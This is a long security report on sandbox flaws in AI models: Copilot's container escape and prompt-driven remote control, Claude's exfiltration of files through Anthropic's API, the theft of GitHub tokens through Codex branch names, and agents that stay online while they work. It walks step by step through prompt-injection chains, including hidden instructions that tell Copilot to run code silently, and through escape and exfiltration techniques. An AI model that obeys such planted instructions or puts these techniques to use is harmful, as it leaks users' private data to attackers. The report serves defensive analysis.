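The copy was most useful for investigating a web service Lahav had noticed during his first look around. The service was listening on the same machine as the sandbox, but it answered every request with a "not found" error, and he could not see which program ran it. He now found the same service in ordinary Container Apps and on machines run by Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS). Container Apps is built on AKS, which lets customers run containers across a group of virtual machines.

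Lahav had tried a handful of addresses on the service by hand and given up. In his own container app he could install any tools he liked, so he tried millions of addresses automatically. One returned an error saying that the request lacked a name.

### A service on the host that wrote files as root

The service belonged to Artifact Streaming, a feature that lets a container start before the host has downloaded all of the container's software. Microsoft says this can shorten start-up by more than 15%. An error message on a Microsoft troubleshooting page shows the feature contacting the same local address, which supports Lahav's identification of the service.

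Among other tasks, the service wrote configuration files that tell the host where to download container software. It ran as root and required no password, and code in Copilot's container could contact it. Its developers may have assumed that only the host's own programs would do so, much as AWS assumed of the metadata endpoint.

Each request included a name for the configuration, which the service used to decide where to save the file. The service did not check whether the name led to another part of the disk, a flaw called path traversal.

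Lahav could tell that he was creating files, but not where. He assumed that the service ran in a neighbouring container with no network access, which would have made the flaw nearly worthless, and put the project aside for about a month. When he returned to it, he realised that he could use an error message he had considered an obstacle. The service returned an error if a file already existed and reported success if it did not, so he could test for any file he could name. He worked through a long list and found files that Linux creates when a cloud virtual machine first starts. An application container would not have them, so the service had to be writing to the host.

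He still did not know what the service wrote. But the container's folder for uploaded documents was on the host's disk, so he had the service save a file there and opened it from inside the sandbox. Most of the text was fixed, but the service had copied the name from his request into the middle of it without filtering, so a specially written name could add extra lines.

By combining these weaknesses, Lahav could write almost any text to a file of his choice on the host. He used this to make the host run his own program as root. He then sent commands from the sandbox to that program through the shared folder and received the results the same way. Lahav counts five flaws in all.

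| Flaw | Where it was | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code could edit the start-up script | Dynamic Sessions | Becoming root in the container |
| The container could reach the host's network services | Dynamic Sessions | Contacting the file-writing service |
| The service required no authentication | Artifact Streaming's service | Giving it orders |
| The service did not check where a name led | Artifact Streaming's service | Writing outside its own folder |
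| The service did not filter the name's text | Artifact Streaming's service | Choosing what it wrote |

Repairing any of the last four would probably have blocked this escape. The first is different.

### Whether the escape needed root in the container

It appears that becoming root in the container helped Lahav find the escape but was not necessary to carry it out, even though he included the step in his finished attack. In his full report, he describes finding the service and sending it requests from the ordinary account before he became root, and he writes that anyone able to reach it could turn that access into control of the host. Microsoft also does not list root among the conditions in its advisory. The abstract for his CODE BLUE conference talk, *ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), could give the impression that the escape depended on root, because he writes there that he became root "to unlock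 a hidden attack surface".

This partly supports both sides of the 2025 argument. Root access did help an attacker-minded researcher make progress, as the worried commenters expected, though most of what he learned from it was already public. Microsoft's moderate rating still looks fair for the flaw that Eye Security reported. The sceptics' confidence in the container was less justified, because by early 2026 ordinary code could escape it. Bernard does not mention the Artifact Streaming service, and Microsoft may have added it after his tests.

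Some commenters had reasonably expected the escape to come through the shared Linux kernel. In May, Microsoft's *Apply Copy Fail and DirtyFrag CVE mitigations at-scale* (2026) described how AKS customers could protect their machines from newly disclosed kernel flaws that let a container gain root access to its host.

Microsoft closed the route to root on 19 March 2026 and fixed the host flaws in mid-April. If the escape did not need root, an attacker could probably still have escaped from an ordinary account in the weeks between.

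### From the host to the victim's Copilot

Microsoft had blocked the container's traffic but not the host's. The host needed internet access to download software and communicate with the rest of Azure, so a program running on it could connect to an attacker's server.

Lahav first used this to take files. His program watched the folder where Copilot placed uploaded documents and sent them out over the host's connection. He found the result a little disappointing because an attacker would get only the data placed in the sandbox during one conversation, which leaves out most of a user's email and files.

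About a week later he realised that the connection could also bring instructions in. In his example, an employee receives a long form from a company he is about to sign a contract with and gives it to Copilot to complete. The Word document contains instructions hidden behind a white rectangle. They tell Copilot to run a program, keep quiet about it and treat the program's output as its next instructions. The attack then proceeds as follows:

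1. The program escapes to the host and connects to the attacker's server.
2. The attacker types a question, such as what the employee has on his calendar today.
3. The question passes through the host and the shared folder into the sandbox, where the program prints it.
4. Copilot reads the printed question, looks up the answer with the employee's own access and passes it back to the sandbox.
5. The host sends the answer to the attacker, who can ask another question.

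This continues until Copilot reaches its turn limit. An attendee's notes, *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, describe a demonstration from Lahav's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The calendar showed a meeting about acquiring a company, and the attacker's next question was about that company. The employee saw only Copilot's work on the form.

Lahav calls this remote prompt execution. The attacker does not need to steal a password or token, because the victim's Copilot already has access and reads the data. But the attacker can do only what Copilot can do. According to the notes, Copilot could read a great deal but could not edit files, so Lahav ruled out ransomware.

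Rubrik's publicity claimed more than Lahav's report describes. In SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026), an interview that Rubrik sponsored, the head of Lahav's team speaks of reaching Azure's backend and having "basically free access" to a customer's files. In the report, the attacker could take documents from the sandbox and ask one victim's Copilot questions, but did not get to browse Microsoft's file storage.

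An attacker can sometimes get this kind of control without an escape. Lahav names Reprompt, an earlier attack by the security company Varonis, as the closest to his own. Reprompt used Copilot's intended internet features, and a server supplied each new instruction based on the previous answer. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar result in another Microsoft product, where a malicious add-on called a Skill fetched commands from an attacker's server and returned email, files and chat history.

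Lahav writes that any form of prompt injection could start his attack, not only hidden text in a Word document. Microsoft has struggled to keep injected instructions out. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through emails, without a click from the victim.

### Limits of the demonstration

Lahav recorded the final demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the host flaw, so he simulated the internet connection to the attacker. He writes that everything else was real. The recording therefore does not show a complete attack reaching a distant server, but the simulated step is plausible because he reports sending files out over the host's actual connection earlier in the research. Lahav also gives no success rate for the hidden instructions, and Copilot occasionally inspected his disguised code and declined to run it.

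Controlling the host did not give Lahav access to other customers' containers. He looked for them and found that his was the only customer workload there.

It is less clear how his escape fits Microsoft's description of the product. In its *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions overview*, Microsoft promises that sessions are isolated from each other "and from the host environment", each in a sandbox built with Hyper-V, its virtual-machine software. Lahav does not discuss Hyper-V. The host he took over may itself have been a virtual machine reserved for a single session, with the Hyper-V boundary around it. He would then have left the container but stayed inside the boundary that separates customers. This would explain why he was alone, but neither he nor Microsoft confirms it, and he does not report trying to break out of the virtual machine.

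A host that downloads private software and receives commands from a cloud's management system would normally hold credentials. Lahav mentions none and does not say whether he searched for them, so his report does not establish what else an attacker could have reached from the host.

### Microsoft's advisory and repairs

Lahav had reported both the route to root and the host flaw on 10 February 2026. Microsoft paid him $48,000 for the host flaw and assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-32193, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

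Microsoft published its own account, *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), on 9 June. The company credits Lahav, rates the flaw as critical and states that nobody had exploited it. MITRE's public vulnerability record, *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which also listed no exploitation but described the potential technical impact as total.

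Microsoft names only AKS in the advisory, but Lahav also lists Azure Container Apps, Azure Dynamic Sessions and Microsoft Copilot as affected. A Copilot customer who read the advisory would not have learned that the flaw had affected the assistant. Microsoft may have named only AKS because AKS customers had to install a new system image on their machines, whereas Microsoft could itself update the machines that run Copilot.

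Lahav records a fix in mid-April, and the advisory appeared about eight weeks later. However, the version number of the first corrected AKS release seems to contain the date 13 February, three days after his report. Microsoft may have prepared a fix quickly and taken until April to install it everywhere, but the advisory does not explain this.

Neither account describes how Microsoft changed the service. At Black Hat, Lahav advised cloud providers to limit containers' access to the host's network and to secure internal services as carefully as public ones. For a sandbox, limiting access is the more durable measure. Requiring a password and checking names would fix this service, but a container that cannot contact any of the host's services also cannot be used to exploit undiscovered flaws in them.

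### One service beneath four products

Microsoft had secured Copilot's container well enough to impress two sets of researchers. The escape used a feature that started containers faster but played no part in isolating them. A review limited to the sandbox's own code could easily have missed this problem, just as it could have missed the files that Google's build system added to Gemini's sandbox.

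On 17 July 2026, Microsoft announced in its *Release Notes* (2026) that Artifact Streaming was generally available to AKS customers. Lahav had found the feature's service on the machines beneath Copilot months earlier. Copilot's users were therefore exposed to a flaw in the feature before Microsoft declared it generally available.

Because the infrastructure was shared, the flaw also mattered to companies that had never let strangers run code. Lahav warns that a server-side request forgery flaw, like the one in Copilot Studio, could have given an attacker control of the host if the vulnerable application could reach the service. That application could be an ordinary website running in Container Apps.

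That version of the attack would have been harder than the one Lahav demonstrated. The service wrote files only in response to a PUT request, which a feature that fetches web pages rarely sends. His method also relied on files he had already placed in a folder shared with the host, and he does not show how an outsider with only a forged request would have succeeded without them.

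## Claude's code execution: files sent out through Anthropic's own API

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger showed that a stranger's document could make Claude send a user's past conversation to an attacker. Code inside the sandbox uploaded the conversation through Anthropic's own API, the interface that other companies' programs use to work with Claude. Anthropic's network rules allowed connections to that address, so the code did not need to escape the sandbox or use an overlooked exit such as DNS. Anthropic later closed the same route in Claude Cowork, a related product whose sandbox ran on the user's computer, but its published account of that fix does not cover the hosted sandbox where Rehberger found the problem.

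### A package setting that also allowed Anthropic's API

Claude gained a hosted code interpreter on 9 September 2025. Willison (2025) explored it the same day in *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter*. Code ran as root in a Linux container with 9 GB of memory. Requests to ordinary websites failed, but a Python package installed normally. The container's settings pointed to a proxy, and Anthropic's help page listed the addresses the proxy allowed.

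Neither Willison nor Rehberger reports finding a credential for Anthropic's systems in the container. The container's settings exempted the metadata endpoint from the proxy, but Willison does not describe trying to reach it. Anthropic runs each sandbox in gVisor and does not share sandboxes between users.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger went through the list of allowed addresses. Anthropic called the default setting "Package managers only" and described it as a way to install software from approved sources. But the first address on the list was api.anthropic.com, which is not a package registry. Rehberger first considered sending stolen text to an attacker's account as chat messages. He then found that the Files API, which lets customers store documents for Claude to use later, was better suited to theft.

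### How the file reached the attacker's account

Suppose a consultant has discussed a client's merger with Claude. She later asks Claude to summarise a report from someone she doesn't know, and the report contains hidden instructions.

1. Following the instructions, Claude looks up her last conversation, using a feature that lets it search past chats, and saves the text to a file in the sandbox.
2. Claude runs a short program that uploads the file to the Files API. The program uses an API key, a password that identifies an account, which the attacker included in the report.
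3. The proxy finds the address on its list and lets the upload through.
4. Anthropic's server stores the file in the account that the key belongs to, which is the attacker's.

The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, because the attack works with the attacker's own.

The proxy could not prevent this by checking the destination, since every customer of the API uses the same address. Only the API key in the request determines whose account receives the file, so an attacker could use their own key to send the file to their account.

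AWS's sandbox mode had the same weakness, because code that could reach S3 could write to an outsider's storage. Other addresses on Anthropic's list of permitted destinations may have it too. Willison suspected at launch that allowing github.com opened many more ways to send data out, since anyone can have an account there. Rehberger also thought other permitted addresses might work, but neither reports a test.

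According to Anthropic's *Files API*, customers cannot download files they uploaded themselves. An attacker can still refer to the stolen file in a message and ask Claude about its contents, which is how Rehberger opened the file in his demonstration.

### Upload limits and uneven reliability

Rehberger gives the limit as 30 MB per upload and cites the Files API's documentation. But in August 2025 Anthropic documented a limit of 500 MB per file, with 100 GB of storage for each organisation. Rehberger may have taken the lower figure from the limit for files in ordinary Claude chats, which it matches. Even 30 MB is far more than most conversations contain, and an attacker could upload several files. Sending 30 MB by DNS tunnelling, at 112 bytes per lookup, would take about 270,000 lookups.

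The attack was unreliable. It worked on Rehberger's first attempt, which he had not recorded, and then failed for a long time because Claude refused the instructions. The visible API key was a particular trigger for refusals, and disguising it did not work reliably. Rehberger eventually got past the refusals by surrounding the upload with harmless code. He gives no success rate, so his demonstration shows only that the attack was possible with the model he used.

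In Rehberger's experience, Claude repeatedly detected something unusual. This suggests that Anthropic's engineers went too far when they argued in 2026 that defences in the model could not have helped against this kind of upload because there was nothing unusual to detect. But an attacker can test different versions on their own account and send the victim only one that works.

### A report closed within an hour

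Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October through HackerOne, a service that handles security reports for companies. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed and published his findings, arguing that the problem was one of security, which protects against adversaries, rather than safety, which protects against accidents.

On 30 October he updated his post to say that Anthropic had confirmed this kind of data theft was in scope. Anthropic said it should not have closed the report and blamed a process error. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Claude enables data leak via prompt* adds that Anthropic still considered the risk publicly documented. In its correction, Anthropic reclassified the report but did not commit to changing the sandbox.

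The first classification had some basis, because the attack begins when a model obeys an attacker's instructions. But the list of permitted addresses is a network setting, which Anthropic could change without retraining Claude. Its engineers later came to much the same view. Writing about Cowork in May 2026, Anthropic reported that the established isolation software had held up and that "our custom allowlist proxy was the piece that failed."

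### Whether watching Claude is enough

Anthropic had warned users about data theft from the start. Its help page for the feature, *Create and edit files with Claude*, explains that hidden instructions could trick Claude into reading sensitive data and sending it out through the sandbox's network connection. Anthropic recommends that users monitor Claude and stop it if it accesses data unexpectedly.

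The warning describes the general attack well but omits Rehberger's discovery that the "Package managers only" setting allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. A careful reader would learn that network access was risky and might then choose that setting as the cautious option.

To follow the advice to watch Claude, the consultant would have to open the details of a command while it was running, notice the upload, and realise that the key belonged to someone else. Seeing Anthropic's address would probably reassure her. A small file might also finish uploading before she had read the command, and stopping Claude afterwards would not get it back. Willison thought the advice unfairly left the problem to users, though he was not sure what more Anthropic could do.

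Anthropic's own data is another reason for doubt. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the permission requests it showed them, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. Most of those users were developers, and Claude Code waited for their answer. The consultant may not read code at all, and in Rehberger's attack the code ran without waiting for her approval.

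The help page also mentions a classifier, a program that looks for prompt injection and stops Claude when it detects it. The classifier is more useful than asking the consultant to keep watch, but it will sometimes miss an attack.

### The same route in Cowork and in ordinary chats

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, a security company demonstrated the same upload there. Cowork helps office workers with the files on their computers. At the time it ran code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer, so it was not a hosted sandbox, but its allowlist also included Anthropic's API. (Anthropic has since added Cowork sessions that run on its servers.)

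PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates an attack in which a user connects a folder of property documents to Cowork and adds a Word file that appears to contain instructions for analysing them. The file also contains the attacker's instructions in tiny white letters. Claude follows these and, without ever asking the user for approval, uploads the largest document it can find, a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial US Social Security numbers.

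PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in this demonstration. In another test, a malicious software guide led Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records the same way, although that model was known to resist prompt injection better. Two days later, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to change Cowork's virtual machine and how it interacted with the API.

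The route was also still open in the hosted sandbox. On 18 March, nearly five months after Rehberger's report, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described an attack on an ordinary Claude chat with default settings. Luz's team at Oasis Security found that an attacker could use a link instead of a malicious document. The link could open Claude with a question already typed in and further instructions hidden from view. Another flaw let an attacker place a search advertisement that displayed a genuine claude.com address but led to such a link. When the user pressed Enter, Claude could search past conversations for sensitive material and upload it to the attacker's account.

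Anthropic fixed the hidden-instructions issue. Luz's post, last updated on 27 May, describes the remaining issues, which would include the upload, as "currently being addressed".

### What Anthropic changed

In May, Anthropic described a completed fix for Cowork. Each virtual machine receives a token for its session, and a new proxy inside the machine forwards requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry that token. If Claude follows hidden instructions and tries to use an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. An attacker who told Claude to use the session's token instead would gain little, because the token does not belong to the attacker's account.

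The proxy also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from the web. Otherwise, a request with a valid token might still send data out by making a server contact an address the attacker chose.

Anthropic does not name the outsiders who reported the Cowork problem, but Willison (2026) recognised the route as one he had written about before. Both Anthropic's account and InfoQ's summary of it, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), describe the token check as a change to Cowork. In November 2026, Anthropic's help page for the hosted sandbox still listed api.anthropic.com among the approved addresses and advised users to monitor Claude.

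Even so, the attack may no longer work in ordinary chats. Anthropic could have kept the address on the list but started checking credentials or blocked only file uploads. The help page mentions neither measure, so users have no good way to tell.

The page is also inconsistent about network access on Team plans. One passage gives the default as off and another as on, with access to package managers, so the owner of a Team account would have to check the setting. Network access is on by default for individual plans and off for Enterprise plans.

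### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to turn off the sandbox's network access. Code then cannot send data to Anthropic's API, GitHub or anywhere else, provided the block also covers DNS. Claude can still analyse a spreadsheet or produce a chart using the packages already in the container. But its code cannot fetch live data from the web or install more packages, so a user whose file needs an unusual Python library would have to convert the file first or do the work elsewhere.

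This setting eliminates the risk only for the sandbox's own connection, although Anthropic's help page says it "eliminates this risk entirely". According to the same page, connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a company's document store, keep working. Claude also has a tool outside the sandbox for reading web pages. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a flaw in that tool's restrictions, found by Ayush Paul, that made the tool another possible way to send data out.

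Anthropic could instead give the sandbox a separate address for the few API functions it needs and remove the general address from the list. If the separate service couldn't store files in another customer's account, the proxy could go on checking only destinations. Most people using Claude to edit documents would notice no difference, but a developer who wanted Claude to write and test a program using the public API would have to run the test somewhere else. Anthropic would also have to maintain the extra service and make sure no function added later reopened the leak. GitHub would need a separate solution.

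Anthropic chose the third remedy for Cowork. It resembles Rehberger's original recommendation that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. It preserves package installation and the API functions that the product needs, but it also blocks legitimate use of a second account. If the consultant's employer gave her its own API key, the proxy would reject that key along with an attacker's, because it cannot distinguish a key she trusts from one she doesn't.

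Checking the key also requires the proxy to decrypt the request, so the proxy can read everything else in it. In September 2025, Willison noted on the forum Hacker News, posting as simonw, that Anthropic was already using its own certificate to intercept encrypted traffic in the hosted sandbox. This suggests Anthropic had much of the necessary machinery before Rehberger's report.

Anthropic put Cowork's proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's. The hosted sandbox would need a different arrangement because code there ran as root when Willison tested it, and root could probably interfere with a proxy in the same container. A proxy outside the container, like the one that handles Claude Code's GitHub credentials, would be safer. Anthropic could still match each request to the right user because it would run both the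 proxy and the container.

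## OpenAI Codex: GitHub tokens exposed during environment setup

To clone a private repository, a cloud coding agent needs a credential that a chat assistant's sandbox usually doesn't need. OpenAI's Codex uses a token that gives access to the user's GitHub account. In December 2025, BeyondTrust, which had also found the DNS leak in Amazon's interpreter, told OpenAI that an attacker could steal this token by giving a branch of the repository a specially written name. The attack worked while OpenAI's system was preparing the container, before the model had issued any commands.

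### Network access and secrets at each step

Developers can store two kinds of values in a Codex environment. Environment variables are ordinary settings, such as the address of a test server, and programs can read them throughout the task. Secrets are meant for passwords and keys. OpenAI adds an extra layer of encryption to secrets, decrypts them only to run a task, and supplies them only to setup scripts.

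OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a "two-phase runtime model" in which OpenAI removes secrets before the agent phase begins. The table is based on OpenAI's documentation, except for the GitHub token entry, which comes from press reports of BeyondTrust's research.

| Step | Internet access | Credentials in the container |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the repository | Yes | The user's GitHub token |
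| Running the setup script | Yes, unrestricted | Secrets and environment variables |
| Storing the prepared container for up to 12 hours | No code runs | Any credential that setup saved to a file |
| Agent phase | Off by default | Environment variables, and any credential that setup saved to a file |

When a later task reuses a stored container, Codex switches to the task's branch and can run a maintenance script to update packages, which normally requires internet access. OpenAI's guide does not specify whether this script also receives the secrets.

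The design works well if the setup script uses a secret without saving it, because the secret is gone by the time Codex might follow malicious instructions in a README. But OpenAI removes only the values it supplied, not copies a script made. In the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a developer describes a setup script that adds a GitHub token to Git's settings file to download private code. Unless the script deleted the token, the agent, or a colleague's agent using the same stored container, could still read it. OpenAI discards stored containers when someone changes the environment's secrets, which at least removes copies of a secret the developer has replaced.

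Removing secrets early is also inconvenient for some projects. *Codex best practices for persistent secrets* describes a program that needs API keys whenever it runs because it calls other companies' language models. To let Codex test the program properly, the developer would have to give up two protections by storing the keys as environment variables, which the agent could read, and allowing the agent internet access, which the calls require.

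### Agent internet access since 2025

When Codex launched on 16 May 2025, users could not give the agent internet access. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes each agent as running in its own container with no internet connection. OpenAI added internet access as an option in early June, according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. Willison thought this looked sensible because access was off by default and users who turned it on could apply an allowlist.

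OpenAI offers a preset allowlist of about 70 domains that developers commonly need for code and packages. A developer can also write a list from scratch or allow every domain. Another setting limits the agent to request types that normally fetch information rather than submit it.

These restrictions are useful but leave gaps. The preset includes github.com, which is also a possible route for data to leave Claude's sandbox. Data can also leave in the address of a page the agent requests, as in Piltch's attack on ChatGPT. PromptArmor warns that the preset contains "multiple data egress risks" and that attacks researchers have already demonstrated, which depend on deceiving the agent, still work.

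OpenAI renamed the service Codex web in December 2025, as Willison noticed, but kept the name Codex cloud in its documentation. In June 2026 it still described the agent phase as offline by default.

The setup script runs with unrestricted internet access whichever of these options a developer chooses, even one that denies the agent all access.

### Why setup is the most exposed step

In the earlier example, a developer wants Codex to fix a bug in how an app prints dates. The app uses several public packages and a date library that her company keeps in another private repository. Setup needs network access to download the packages from public registries and the library from GitHub, and it also needs a credential for the library. The developer in the forum thread could not fetch the project's private code during setup because OpenAI's system was not delivering secrets properly at the time.

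Once these downloads finish, the agent can usually edit files and run tests offline. It does not need GitHub access either, because any pull request comes after the agent finishes. OpenAI can therefore remove network access and the secrets after setup, but not before.

Setup also runs a lot of code that the developer did not write. Many package managers let a package run its own program during installation, for example to compile part of itself for the computer's processor. A package usually depends on others, so installing one can run programs from packages the developer has never heard of.

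On Linux, a program normally passes its environment variables to any program it starts. If the setup script receives the date library's token this way and then installs the public packages, the package manager and each package's installation program inherit the token. An attacker who had tampered with one of those packages could read the token and send it to any website, without needing DNS tunnelling or a permitted address that accepts uploads. OpenAI passes the traffic through a proxy to prevent abuse, but there is little basis for rejecting an upload to an unfamiliar site when the proxy must allow the whole internet.

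The developer can reduce this risk by downloading the private library first and removing the token before installing any public packages. She can also limit the token to reading that one library, and turn off install scripts for packages that work without them. OpenAI lists malware among the risks of giving the agent internet access. A malicious package is more dangerous during setup because it can read the secrets as well as use the network.

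### A branch name that ran as a command

BeyondTrust's attack did not need a malicious package. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers noticed a disguised token while studying how Codex connects to GitHub. The token was visible only briefly and soon expired, so they looked for a way to extract it while it still worked.

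Researchers found a flaw in how Codex handled branch names. When a user starts a task, the browser sends OpenAI a request with the user's instructions, the environment and the name of the branch to work on. OpenAI's system inserted the branch name into a command it ran while preparing the container.

A shell, the program that carries out such commands, treats certain punctuation marks as the end of one command and the text after them as another. OpenAI's system neither checked the branch name for these marks nor made the shell treat the name as plain text. Someone could therefore write a name that began normally and continued with a command, and the shell would run that command too. Security specialists call this command injection, and it was a familiar flaw in web software long before language models.

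The injected command could capture the GitHub token because the container passed it in readable form while cloning the repository, according to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*. BeyondTrust's researchers retrieved tokens in tests through the task's output and through requests to an outside server, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

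Some descriptions make this sound like an escape from the container. In *AI Security*, a summary of BeyondTrust's post, hasamba calls it a "container shell escape". The attacker's text broke out of the command it was inserted into and ran as a separate command, but still inside the container. The press reports do not describe BeyondTrust reaching the host or another customer's container.

### From one user's token to a whole team's

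An attacker who typed a malicious branch name into their own request would obtain only their own token. To steal someone else's, they had to put the name where another person would use it, which BeyondTrust did by creating a real branch on GitHub.

Suppose the company hires a contractor to work on the date app and lets him create branches in its repository. He creates one whose name contains a hidden command. GitHub does not allow ordinary spaces in branch names, but the command still works because a shell has other ways to represent a space. When the developer runs Codex on this branch, her container clones the repository and runs the command, which sends the contractor her token. The same happens to every colleague who runs Codex on the branch.

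A branch name containing a command would look odd in a menu, so the researchers disguised it. They began the name with "main", the usual name for a project's principal branch, and added dozens of ideographic spaces, which are wide blank characters used in Chinese and Japanese text. The spaces pushed the command out of view, and according to SC Media, the Codex interface showed only "main".

The attack would affect more people if the malicious branch became the repository's default, because Codex would then be more likely to run on it. Changing the default is harder than some reports suggest, since GitHub normally lets only a repository's administrators do it. The contractor would have to persuade a colleague to choose his branch or wait for someone to pick it by mistake.

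The contractor could already read the date app, so he would gain little from a token that opened only that repository. But Codex's connection to GitHub had broad permissions by default. According to hasamba, these covered repositories, automated workflows and an organisation's private resources, if the organisation had authorised the connection. The developer's token might therefore open the company's payment software too. Kinnaird McQuade of BeyondTrust described the result as "read/write access to a victim's entire codebase", in a post quoted by The Hacker News. With write access, a thief could alter code that the company later ships to its customers. The potential damage to each victim depended on what that person could access and had authorised Codex to use.

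The tokens were short-lived, but SecurityWeek notes that an automated attack could use one before it expired. BeyondTrust automated the attack so that it could collect tokens from several users of one repository.

A second version of the attack used Codex's code reviews, which a user can request by mentioning Codex in a pull request comment. The researchers opened a pull request from a branch with a malicious name and mentioned Codex, which started a review container that ran their command. This exposed an installation access token, which GitHub issues to an app for the account or organisation that has installed it. In a company, such a token could cover repositories that the person requesting the review could not open. An attacker who could request reviews might also not need to wait for a colleague to start a task.

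### Tokens in task logs

BeyondTrust described another route that started on the developer's own computer, where Codex's desktop software kept the user's login details in a file. VPN Central's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection* explains that someone who copied this file could contact OpenAI's servers as that user, request the history of their cloud tasks and find GitHub tokens in the containers' logs.

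It is unclear whether ordinary tasks left tokens in those logs. Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports only that the researchers retrieved tokens by reading task history and logs. According to SiliconANGLE, an attacker could use the stolen login to repeat the branch-name attack through OpenAI's API. The two accounts are consistent if the attacker started a task with a malicious branch name, had the injected command print the token, and then read it in the log. In that case, fixing the branch-name flaw would also have prevented attackers from getting tokens this way.

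This route was less alarming than the planted branch because the attacker needed access to the developer's computer, which probably held other valuable credentials. Tokens in logs from a week earlier would also have expired. But an attacker with the login file from a compromised laptop didn't need to find a GitHub password to reach the private repositories that the laptop's owner had connected to Codex.

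### An attack that did not involve the model

In the branch-name attack, OpenAI's setup software assembled the command and the shell ran it before the agent phase began, so Codex's language model was not involved. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped it. hasamba lists crafted prompts as a possible attack method, but Tyler Jespersen, the BeyondTrust researcher quoted by The Hacker News, places the flaw in the branch-name field of the request that creates a task.

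Turning off the agent's internet access in every environment would not have protected a company's tokens either, because the command ran during setup, when the container was connected to the internet. Removing secrets before the agent phase came too late for the same reason.

An allowlist that limited the container to GitHub and a few package registries during setup might have made the theft harder, because the injected command could not have sent the token directly to the attacker's server. But the attacker might have left the token somewhere on GitHub instead, since setup needs access to GitHub. The reliable fix was to stop the name from running as a command.

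Another attack on Codex did begin by deceiving a model. Worty and Madder (2026) carried it out against an automated workflow in Codex's public repository, not its cloud containers, and describe it in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*.

### OpenAI's repairs

BeyondTrust reported the flaw through the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd. OpenAI deployed a first fix within a week. The dates below come from hasamba and SiliconANGLE.

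| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw |
| 23 December | OpenAI deploys an initial fix for the command injection |
| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI fixes the way branch names could break out of a shell command |
| 30 January | OpenAI strengthens the shell protections and limits the token's access to GitHub |
| 5 February | OpenAI rates the flaw "Critical (Priority 1)" and permits publication |
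| 30 March | BeyondTrust publishes |

The Hacker News dates the patch to 5 February. Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens* supports the longer timeline, in which OpenAI made the last fix on 30 January and the rating followed. On either date, OpenAI had finished well before BeyondTrust published. CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026) found no report of active exploitation, though OpenAI did not immediately answer its questions.

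The highest rating seems fair. An attacker needed some access to a shared repository, which rules out most strangers. But the victim only had to run an ordinary task on a branch that looked normal, and the attacker could then gain access to far more than they started with.

OpenAI introduced stricter validation and better escaping of branch names. The validation rejects names with characters that a normal branch has no reason to contain. The escaping marks the name as plain text, so the shell does not act on any punctuation inside it. Either measure would stop the attack if it were complete, and using both gives some protection when one has a gap. The first fix may have had a gap, since OpenAI had to fix its handling of branch names again a month later.

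According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI also reduced the token's exposure inside the container, its scope (what it can open) and its lifetime. These changes would limit the harm from any future flaw in setup. The narrower scope is more valuable here than the shorter lifetime. If the developer's token had opened only the date app, the contractor would have gained little access he didn't already have. A shorter lifetime does less against a thief whose software uses the token within seconds, but it helps against someone who finds a token later in a log or a stored container.

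BeyondTrust advised companies to review the permissions they give coding agents, watch shared repositories for strange branch names and replace GitHub tokens regularly. Reviewing permissions is the most useful of these, because a token cannot give access to a repository that the company never connected. Replacing tokens regularly would do little about the ones in this attack, which expired by themselves, but it matters more for long-lived tokens that developers create and store as secrets, like the one in the forum thread. For its newer Agents API, OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials for other companies' services outside the environment.

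## Devin, Jules and Manus: cloud agents with open internet access

OpenAI keeps Codex offline by default once setup ends. In spring 2025 three other agents stayed online while they worked: Devin, from the company Cognition; Google's Jules; and Manus, a general-purpose agent from the Singapore-based startup Butterfly Effect. Johann Rehberger showed that text planted in a web page, a PDF or a GitHub issue could make them send private data to a stranger. (An issue is a bug report or request, which on a public project almost anyone can post.)

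Rehberger published the results in August 2025 in a daily series of posts called the Month of AI Bugs. He gives no version numbers, so the dates of his tests and reports are the best guide to what he tested. None of the attacks needed a sandbox escape or DNS tunnelling, because the agents could contact his server directly.

| | Devin | Jules | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data within reach | Files and saved secrets | Source code and the conversation | Files and the conversation |
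| Credentials taken | Saved secrets, including Jira and Slack tokens | None shown | Password to its code editor |
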